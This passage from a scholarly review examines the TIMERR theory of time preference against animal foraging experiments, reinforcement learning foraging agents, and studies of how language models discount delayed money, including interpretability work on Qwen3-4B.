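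TIMERR predicts the direction of both changes. In a simplified version, the agent compares the next reward from pressing with the first reward from a new supply. It has a window of 10 seconds and earns 5 microlitres per second. With a starting reward of 90 microlitres and a travel time of 10 seconds, it values leaving at 20 microlitres, or 22% of the starting reward. When all the rewards and delays double, this falls to 15%, so the agent stays longer. It also leaves earlier if it has to wait 3 seconds for the reward from each press. But a rat with a fixed discount rate and no past window could also show both patterns.

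Kane and colleagues tested a separate group of eight rats with a wait of 3 or 12 seconds after each reward. The rats left about 1.4 presses earlier with the longer wait, so they did not ignore it. TIMERR can explain this through its reward-rate estimate. If the longer wait lowered the simplified agent's estimate from 8 to 4 microlitres per second, the value of leaving would rise from 5 to 25, and the agent would leave sooner.

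The same eight rats then chose between two levers, and the results fit TIMERR less well. The first lever gave 40 microlitres after 1 second, and the second gave 40, 80 or 120 microlitres after 1, 2, 4 or 6 seconds. In one version, the wait after the reward was constant, so a longer delay lengthened the trial. In the other version, trial length was constant. Longer delays made the rats less likely to choose the second lever in both versions, but the effect was more than a third smaller when trial length was constant.

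TIMERR's rule predicts the opposite difference if time after the reward matters only through the reward-rate estimate. In the version with a constant wait after the reward, longer delays lengthen the trials and lower that estimate. Waiting then seems to forgo less reward, so delay should deter the rats less than in the other version. If the window is too long for the estimate to change, the two versions should give the same result. A defender of TIMERR could reply that lights marked the start of each trial, so the rats may have learned to include the whole interval.

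Kane and colleagues also fitted ten models to the foraging data, including models with misjudged delays, a reluctance to leave and several kinds of discounting. A weighted average of two exponential curves, similar to the mixtures of discount factors in the previous section, fitted both the foraging data and the lever choices best. They call this quasi-hyperbolic discounting, although it differs from the β–δ model. For three of the eight rats, parameters estimated from the foraging task predicted the lever choices better than parameters estimated from the lever choices themselves.

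The comparison does not refute TIMERR, which was not among the ten models, but it shows that a model without a past window can fit both tasks. Kane and colleagues also found that models of the lever task fitted better when they included rewards from later trials, and these models estimated slower discounting. Ignoring later rewards therefore made the rats seem more impatient than they were.

Other studies have found less agreement between foraging and delayed choice. Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, had four rhesus monkeys alternate between the two tasks. The monkeys were more patient when foraging, and their decisions to leave a food source fitted the optimal rule well without any adjustable parameters. The discount rate from the delayed-choice task predicted those decisions poorly. Each monkey's patience varied from day to day, but on days when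 it was more patient than usual in one task, it was not reliably more patient in the other. If changes in a single past window had caused this variation, patience in the two tasks should have changed together.

In two experiments, Carter, Pedersen and McCullough (2015, *Reassessing intertemporal choice*) found that people also chose closer to the optimum when the options resembled foraging. Seinstra (2017) reports a study of 81 people in which both hyperbolic discounting and reward-rate maximisation described choices well across several kinds of task. We would expect both models to fit well, given the earlier analysis of repeated choices, and these fits don't identify a past window as the cause.

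### Accepting one offer and choosing between two

In 2025, Sutlief and three colleagues raised a more specific objection to TIMERR. Two of them, Tanya Marton and Marshall Hussain Shuler, had helped develop the theory. The group argues that animals and people are near-optimal when they accept or refuse a single offer, but too impatient when they choose between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. They say TIMERR instead predicts impatience in both cases, because its past window can include the option's own rewards.

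Their alternative is the Malapportionment Hypothesis. It proposes that animals know how fast they earn reward inside and outside an activity, but give too little weight to the time they spend outside it. If an agent counts only a fraction ω of the outside time τ, it estimates its overall reward rate as

(r + uωτ)/(t + ωτ),

where u is the outside reward rate. Because ω multiplies both the outside time and the outside reward, the agent's estimate of u remains correct.

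Suppose an agent spends 10 seconds outside and earns 0.3 units per second there. It can choose 2 units after 2.5 seconds or 4.75 units after 8 seconds. The table shows what happens if it counts all 10 outside seconds, if it counts only 3 and reduces the outside reward in proportion, and if it counts only 3 but remembers the full outside reward.

| Outside time and reward as counted | Outside rate | Overall rate with smaller reward | Overall rate with larger reward | Choice between the two | Larger reward offered alone |
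|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, 3 units | 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.431 | Larger | Accept |
| 3 seconds, 0.9 units | 0.3 | 0.527 | 0.514 | Smaller | Accept |
| 3 seconds, 3 units | 1.0 | 0.909 | 0.705 | Smaller | Refuse |

The agent that scales down outside time and reward together makes the wrong choice between the two rewards and loses about 7% of its income. But it still accepts the larger reward when that is the only offer, because 4.75 units in 8 seconds is 0.59 per second, well above the outside rate of 0.3. If the true outside rate were 0.7, it would correctly refuse that offer. The agent that shortens only the time estimates the outside rate at 1 unit per second, so it refuses an offer that would raise its income. Sutlief and colleagues make a similar criticism of the model that Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden fitted to their monkey data, because the model shortens the wait after a reward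 without reducing any reward the animal earns during that time.

However, a TIMERR agent can make the same decisions as the agent in the middle row. The rate it assigns to an option, (aT + r)/(T + t), equals the malapportioned rate if T = ωτ and a = u. If the TIMERR agent has a 3-second window and earns its outside reward steadily, the window contains only 0.9 units of outside reward when the next offer comes, because the last reward from either option is 10 seconds old. The agent is therefore too impatient when it chooses between the two rewards, but accepts or refuses single offers correctly.

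As an earlier example showed, the objection holds for windows slightly longer than the outside time. With a 12-second window, an agent that has just taken the larger reward estimates its reward rate at 0.65 units per second at the next offer, so it refuses another reward worth 0.59 per second. By the following offer, the old reward has left the window and the agent accepts again. It therefore takes every second offer and earns 0.38 units per second instead of 0.43. In this example, only windows between 10 and about 13 seconds cause the mistake, so the contrast between choosing and refusing rules out some window lengths but not the whole theory.

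Changing the outside time could distinguish the two theories. If the outside time doubles to 20 seconds and the outside rate stays at 0.3, an agent that counts 30% of that time will count 6 seconds and switch to the larger reward. A TIMERR agent whose window stays at 3 seconds will keep choosing the smaller one. Sutlief and colleagues cite several experiments in which shorter gaps between trials led to steeper discounting. These results fit their hypothesis better than they fit a fixed window shorter than the gap, but they do not rule out a window that adapts to the length of the gap, or one long enough to include rewards from earlier trials.

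The claim that animals handle single offers well also depends on which decisions it covers. In the published reviews of Sutlief and colleagues' paper, one reviewer pointed out that animals often stay too long at a food source. Sutlief and colleagues replied that their theory covers whether to start an activity, not whether to continue one. On this view, Kane and colleagues' finding that rats stayed too long does not contradict the hypothesis, but the hypothesis does not explain it either.

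Another reviewer asked where the misweighting comes from, and how to tell underestimated outside time from overestimated inside time. The two are equivalent in the formula above, because dividing r and t by ω gives the same overall rate as multiplying the outside time and reward by ω, so these choices alone could not show which one occurred. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* offers a possible cause. In its model, animals track time less precisely when they have less control over the outcome, as between a reward and the next trial, and so they underestimate the wait. But for a complete explanation, they would also have to underestimate any reward earned during that time by the same proportion.

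Sutlief and colleagues wrote that a rigorous test of their hypothesis would require "wholly new experiments". A single experiment could test both their hypothesis and TIMERR if it varied outside time while keeping the outside reward rate fixed, and gave each animal both single offers and pairs of rewards. To test TIMERR's main prediction, the experimenter would also need to estimate each animal's past window separately, by measuring how strongly recent and older rewards affect its next decision.

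## Time preferences measured in trained AI agents

Artificial agents could provide cleaner tests of TIMERR than animals can. An agent's designer knows γ exactly, can limit what the agent remembers, and can change either one while holding the other fixed, whereas a researcher studying a rat or a monkey can only infer how far back the animal's past window reaches. Existing measurements cover reinforcement learning agents that forage in simulated worlds, where delays last tens of steps, and language models that answer questions about money, where delays last from days to years.

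### The marginal value theorem

A forager in a patch of food that is running out has to decide when to leave for a fresh one. Leaving too early means spending too much time travelling, and leaving too late means wasting time on a nearly empty patch. According to the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, the forager maximises its long-run reward rate by leaving when the patch's current reward rate falls to the average rate for the whole environment, including travel. Another step in the patch raises that average if it yields more than the average, and lowers it if it yields less.

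Suppose a patch yields 1 unit on the first step and about 1% less on each further step, and the trip to a fresh patch takes 58 steps. After 91 steps in the patch, the yield has fallen to 0.40 units per step. The forager has then collected 60 units over 149 steps, including the trip, which is also 0.40 per step, so the forager should leave. If the trip took only 30 steps, the forager should leave after 68 steps in the patch, when it still yields 0.51 per step.

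An agent that maximises a discounted return should stay in the patch longer than one that maximises its long-run average reward. Another step in the patch earns the current reward but delays all later rewards. This delay reduces the discounted return by (1 − γ)V, where V is the agent's continuation value when it leaves. The agent should therefore leave when the patch's reward falls to (1 − γ)V, which is lower than the long-run average because V begins with an unrewarded trip. The table shows how many steps an agent should spend in this patch.

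| Travel time | No discounting | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 steps | 68 | 69 | 81 |
| 58 steps | 91 | 93 | 118 |

All of these agents stay longer in a patch when travel takes longer, and none needs a past window to do so. They only need an estimate of what they could earn by leaving. An agent could base this estimate on its recent rewards, as TIMERR proposes, or learn during training how much a patch at a given distance is worth.

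### Twelve foraging agents

Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained neural networks on a task of this kind. Each agent moved around a simulated three-dimensional world with two patches. A patch's reward fell by about 1% with each step the agent spent inside it, and the patch darkened from white to black as the reward fell. When the agent entered one patch, the other immediately refilled. The researchers trained 12 agents, three with each of four discount factors, and varied the distance between the patches across training episodes. They then tested each agent with the patches 6, 8, 10 and 12 metres apart.

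The agents learned to leave a patch before it was empty. On average they spent 122 steps in a patch and 58 travelling to the next. As the theorem predicts, and like many animals, they stayed longer when the patches were farther apart, by about 9.6 steps for each additional metre.

On average, the agents stayed 15.8 steps longer than the optimal time calculated from the theorem. This figure understates how far they were from the best possible behaviour, because Wispinski and colleagues based the calculation on the reward rate that each agent earned. An agent that forages badly earns a lower average rate, which makes its calculated leaving time later. The reported averages imply a calculated stay of about 106 steps. But an agent that travelled for 58 steps and wasted no other time would do best to leave after about 91, so by that standard the agents overstayed by about 30 steps.

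Discounting accounts for much of the overstaying. Agents with a higher γ left closer to the theorem's optimal time, and each increase of 0.001 in γ was associated with about 2.8 fewer steps of overstaying. Wispinski and colleagues also simulated the best leaving time for each discount factor, and the 12 agents overstayed those times by only 0.9 steps on average, with a standard error of 2.8. The discount factor in an agent's objective therefore influences how patient the agent is after training. This was not certain in advance, because a trained network only approximates the best policy.

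Despite the small average, the agents stayed too long when the patches were 6 or 8 metres apart and left too early when they were 12 metres apart, even after the adjustment for discounting. Steeper discounting makes an agent stay longer, so the agents behaved as if they discounted more steeply than their γ implied when the next patch was close and less steeply when it was far away, as a hyperbolic-like discounter would.

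A simpler explanation is that the agents only partly adjust to the distance between patches, and otherwise stay for roughly the time that worked best on average in training. An agent like this will also stay too long when patches are close and leave too early when they are far apart, even if it doesn't treat delay in any special way. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could offer the same agents a choice between a small reward nearby and a larger one further away, and measure the indifference point at several distances.

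### What the agents could know

The agents could have left patches later in worlds with longer trips without estimating their past reward rate. Their sensors measured the colour and distance of any patch in view. The current patch's colour indicated how much reward it was yielding, and the distance to the other patch indicated how long the next trip would take. With γ fixed, an agent that had learned the value of a fresh patch would need no other information to decide when to leave. Most of the agents could see only the quarter of the horizon in front of them, so the other patch was not always in view, but they could have remembered how long the last trip took.

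Each agent had a recurrent memory that received the previous reward and action as inputs, so it could have learned to track its reward rate. The experiment cannot distinguish this from tracking distance, because reward rate and distance changed together. A better test would vary how quickly a patch had recently given rewards while keeping the current colour, the distance and all future rewards the same. An agent that relied on distance would still leave at the same time.

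Wispinski and colleagues also recorded activity in the 256 units of one agent's memory. In some units, activity rose faster during visits that the agent ended early, as other researchers had found in the neurons of foraging monkeys. When the patches were further apart, activity rose over a wider range between entering a patch and leaving it. Wispinski and colleagues compare this wider range to proposals that foragers use an exponential moving average of past rewards to set a threshold for leaving. Such an average would be a form of past window.

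The evidence for this comparison is weak. The correlation between distance and the range of activity in the example unit was 0.25, and the correlation between leaving time and the rate of rise was −0.12. The comparison with a threshold requires activity to reach about the same level whenever the agent leaves a patch at a given distance, but in the broader pattern of activity, the level at departure differed between most of the groups of early and late visits. The study did not test whether any unit tracked recent reward, and a unit that tracked distance would also behave differently when the patches were further apart.

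### Foraging with a learned model of the world

*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) compared three learning algorithms on a two-dimensional version of the task. DreamerV2 learns a model that predicts what will happen next, and improves its policy on 15-step sequences generated by this model. PPO and R2D2 learn directly from experience, without such a model. The discount factor was 0.995 for DreamerV2 and 0.997 for R2D2.

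The patches were 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart, and an agent could cross one square per step. For the reward schedule that Fonseca and colleagues used, the marginal value theorem gives an optimal leaving time of 24 steps at the shortest distance and 40 at the longest. DreamerV2 came close to the optimal times, which were within one quartile of its median on at least three of the four maps. It also stayed somewhat too long on at least three maps, but discounting can explain little of this, because a γ of 0.995 should delay leaving by less than two steps at these distances.

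PPO did much worse. The recommended leaving time fell outside the middle half of PPO's actual leaving times, and the agent stayed longest on the map where it should have left soonest. R2D2 showed no sign of learning the task, so Fonseca and colleagues left it out of the comparison.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute DreamerV2's success to its ability to anticipate future events. However, Wispinski and colleagues' agents had no world model but still adapted to distance and came close to the discounted optimum. Those agents trained for 120 million steps, while Fonseca and colleagues trained theirs for 1.5 million and did not tune any of the three algorithms. PPO might therefore have needed more training rather than a world model.

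This experiment does not show whether an agent needs a direct record of its past rewards to forage well. The memory in R2D2 received the agent's past actions but not its past rewards, and PPO used a similar memory. If either agent had foraged well, it would have shown that such a record is unnecessary. But R2D2 did not learn, and PPO differs from DreamerV2 in so many other ways that its poor performance cannot be attributed to missing reward information. Both agents could also have used a patch's colour to judge how much reward it was giving.

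Neither Wispinski and colleagues nor Fonseca and colleagues fitted a discounting function to their agents' choices or varied the length of the agents' memory. To test TIMERR in such agents, a designer could keep γ and the environment the same and reset the recurrent memory every 50 steps in one group and every 500 in another. Under TIMERR, the group with the shorter memory should discount more steeply. If the agents instead maximise a discounted return, a shorter memory should lead to more errors in estimating continuation value and more variable choices, but it should not make the average discount curve more hyperbolic.

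### Asking language models about money

Experimenters can measure a language model's discount curve by asking it questions, much as they do with people. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between $1,000 immediately and $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. A hyperbola fitted its indifference points closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across a range of models, higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went with a better hyperbolic fit and a worse exponential fit.

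The experimenters excluded models whose answers did not form a consistent curve, so the trend applies only to models that answered consistently. They also compared only two curve shapes. Over this range of delays, a mixture of exponentials can look almost the same as a hyperbola, and the value formula in TIMERR can too when the agent has earned little. The result shows that GPT-4o did not discount these sums exponentially, but it doesn't identify the cause.

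GPT-4o's answers were much less orderly in another experiment. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models lists of eight choices between sums such as 19 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks, and asked each model for the first question at which it would choose the later payment. GPT-4o's answers to the same list varied so much that the researchers compare models like it to random number generators. Some other models gave the same answer every time, whatever the context.

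The researchers also told the models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented, and calculated a discount factor from the answers. The largest possible difference between the two conditions was 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, which both reason before they answer, came close to it. GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented.

The two experiments used different sums, delays and ways of answering, any of which could explain why GPT-4o's answers were orderly in one and scattered in the other. Naming a switching point in a list requires the model to work through all eight questions before it answers, while choosing between two sums does not. The hyperbola may therefore depend on how the experimenter asks the question, which a stable preference would not.

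### Models that want less for waiting longer

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered several models a choice between a smaller sum today and $25, $55 or $85 after a delay of 7 to 180 days. Another set of questions used pairs of sums ranging from $6 and $7 to $40 and $57, sometimes with both payments delayed. They then estimated how the chance of choosing the later payment depended on the extra delay and on the premium, the percentage by which the later payment exceeds the earlier one.

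For Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, the premium needed to make the two payments equally attractive fell as the delay grew, even though the model reasoned before it answered. This is the opposite of both exponential and hyperbolic discounting. In most of the other models, the premium also failed to rise with the delay as expected. The clearest exception was the larger Qwen3-8B.

The Qwen3-8B result is not evidence of hyperbolic discounting, because the statistical model that Tak and colleagues used allows only one family of shapes. It assumes that the premium at the indifference point changes in a straight line with delay, so that it equals c + kt for some constants c and k. The earlier payment divided by the later one is then

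1/(1 + c + kt),

which is a hyperbola whenever k is positive. Their method would therefore draw a hyperbolic indifference curve even for a model that discounted exponentially. It can show whether a model demands more for waiting longer, but not how its discount rate changes with delay.

### One model, several discount rates

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) measured discounting with a questionnaire that psychologists use with people, made up of 27 choices between a sum today and a larger sum later. The scoring assumes that discounting follows a hyperbola and estimates its steepness, k, per day. The value of k was 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B, 0.0016 for Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini, and 0.013 for the comparison group of people. At these rates, $100 in 180 days is worth about $69 today to Qwen3-4B and about $30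 to a typical person.

The models appeared less patient in a closer test. For each of the 27 questions, Rios-Sialer and colleagues kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, until the model's answer changed. A model with a single hyperbolic curve would produce the same k each time. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed on 26 of the 27 questions, with a median k of 0.018 and a maximum of 0.657. The median is seven times the value from the standard questionnaire and would make the model less patient than the people.

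Reasoning made Qwen3-4B even less patient. When it explained its choice before answering, increasing the delayed sum changed its answer on only 10 of the 27 questions, because it often chose the immediate sum however large the delayed one was. For example, it preferred $31 today to $620 in seven days. Answering as a heroin user, it once took $47 today over $924 in 160 days but waited for $925, although it argued for the $47 both times.

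Another of their experiments offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. At the k of 0.0025 from the questionnaire, the $20,000 has a present value of about $13,700 and the $100,000 about $9,900, so Qwen3-4B should take the $20,000. It chose the $100,000 about 97% of the time, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of the model from July 2025, did so about 94% of the time. The discount rate estimated from the questionnaire therefore gave the wrong prediction for other questions about the same kind of trade-off.

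Some prompts in this experiment also set a deadline for the choice to have its effect. If the deadline was between one and five years away, only the payment in six months could arrive in time. About half the time, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the payment that would arrive too late, because it mostly picked whichever option came first in the prompt. With a two-year deadline, its answer changed every time the researchers swapped the order of the options.

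The best of the 30 models tested did much better. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models chose the payment that would arrive by the deadline in 95% to 100% of cases. But the order of the options could still matter when there was no deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose the ten-year payment when it was listed second, but only 23% of the time when it was listed first, so an experimenter who always listed the immediate reward first would have concluded that this model was extremely patient.

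### Time preference inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that determine its choices between earlier and later outcomes. The model has 36 layers, which process text in sequence. The researchers ran the model on two prompts that led to different choices, then copied internal activity from one run into the other to see which components changed the answer. The results from this and other methods suggested that the relevant parts are in layers 17 to 35, especially layer 24.

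Within these layers, the model's activity already ordered time spans from seconds to centuries before the model had chosen an option. The preference became visible only over the few tokens between the user's message and the model's reply, where the activity split into one group for the earlier payment and another for the later one.

The researchers also shifted the preference by calculating a direction in the model's activity that separates short-term from long-term answers, and adding it while the model ran. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by about 3.4. Stronger interventions made the text worse.

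Researchers can therefore locate and change internal causes of a language model's time preference, at least in one small model. These causes do not appear to involve a past window, because the activity represents how far away an outcome is, and the experiments give no evidence that it represents how much reward the model has recently received. The experiments also do not show how the model combines delay with reward size, so whether it computes anything like a hyperbola is unknown. The same layers carried information about how reliable a chain of reasoning was, so they are not specific to time.

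### Whether a past window could explain the answers

A model that answers a hypothetical question about money has earned nothing, so TIMERR would predict that its answers follow a pure hyperbola, with a window T of 1/k. T would be 400 days for Qwen3-4B's questionnaire answers and 625 days for Claude's and Gemini's.

These language models have no equivalent of a past window for estimating reward rate. The prompt contains a short question and no record of income over the past year. Training text may cover many years of human history, but the model did not receive rewards during those years. Reinforcement learning gives language models rewards, but its steps are words or turns of conversation rather than days, and the discount factor γ is usually 1.

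The window would also have to change from one question to the next. The k values that Rios-Sialer and colleagues found by varying the later sum imply a median T of 56 days for Qwen3-4B, but a T of 1.5 days for the question with the highest k. TIMERR allows the window to adapt to the environment, but these questions came from the same questionnaire, and the model gained no experience between them.

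Human writing is a more plausible source of the hyperbola. Language models learn to predict text in which people describe, recommend and explain choices about money, and people mostly discount hyperbolically. A model that learned the average of many writers with different discount rates could also produce a hyperbolic-like curve, even if each writer discounted exponentially. We would also expect the hyperbola to fit more capable models better if those models reproduce human patterns more accurately.

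The effects of personas support this explanation. When Qwen3-4B answered the questionnaire in the role of a heroin user, its k rose from 0.0025 to 0.0041. Among people, k was about twice as high in heroin users as in the comparison group. The model's past rewards were the same in both roles, so only the description could have caused the change. When Qwen3-8B reasoned in this role, its choices became more patient and its reasoning mentioned building better habits, which resembles advice about recovery more than the choices of people who use heroin. Qwen3-4B's reasoning likewise repeated stock financial phrases about liquidity and opportunity cost, regardless of the amounts.

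Imitation alone does not explain why the models' k values on the standard questionnaire were between a third and an eighth of the human figure. Training to give helpful answers may have made the models more patient, since sensible financial advice usually favours waiting for a much larger sum. Difficulty could also matter, as Enke and colleagues found it does in people. But if difficulty were the main cause in language models, we might expect the most capable models to look the least hyperbolic, and the reported trend is the opposite.

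These experiments are poor tests of TIMERR because none of them gave a model a history of rewards and varied it. Mazyaki and colleagues changed the persona, the country and the instructions. Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed the deadline, the sums and the wording, and left multi-turn conversations and agentic tasks to future work.

Experimenters could test TIMERR properly on a language model, because they can write the model's entire recent history into the prompt. Suppose the model has earned nothing so far in a game played in rounds, and its final offer is a choice between 10 points after a wait of 10 rounds and a smaller number of points immediately. The game ends when it collects either reward. If the model followed TIMERR and treated the whole game so far as its past window, it would value the delayed reward at 5 points if it had played 10 rounds so far and at 8 points if it had played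 40. A model that only subtracted the income it expected to lose by waiting would value the delayed reward at 10 points in both cases.

The experimenter would need to pad the shorter prompt with irrelevant text so that both had the same length, and to swap the order of the options. Other prompts could include steady earnings in the earlier rounds. TIMERR and a simple subtraction of lost income both predict that these earnings would make the model less willing to wait, so these prompts would test whether the model uses its reward history at all. Only the prompts with empty histories of different lengths would test whether it divides by the sum of the window and the wait.
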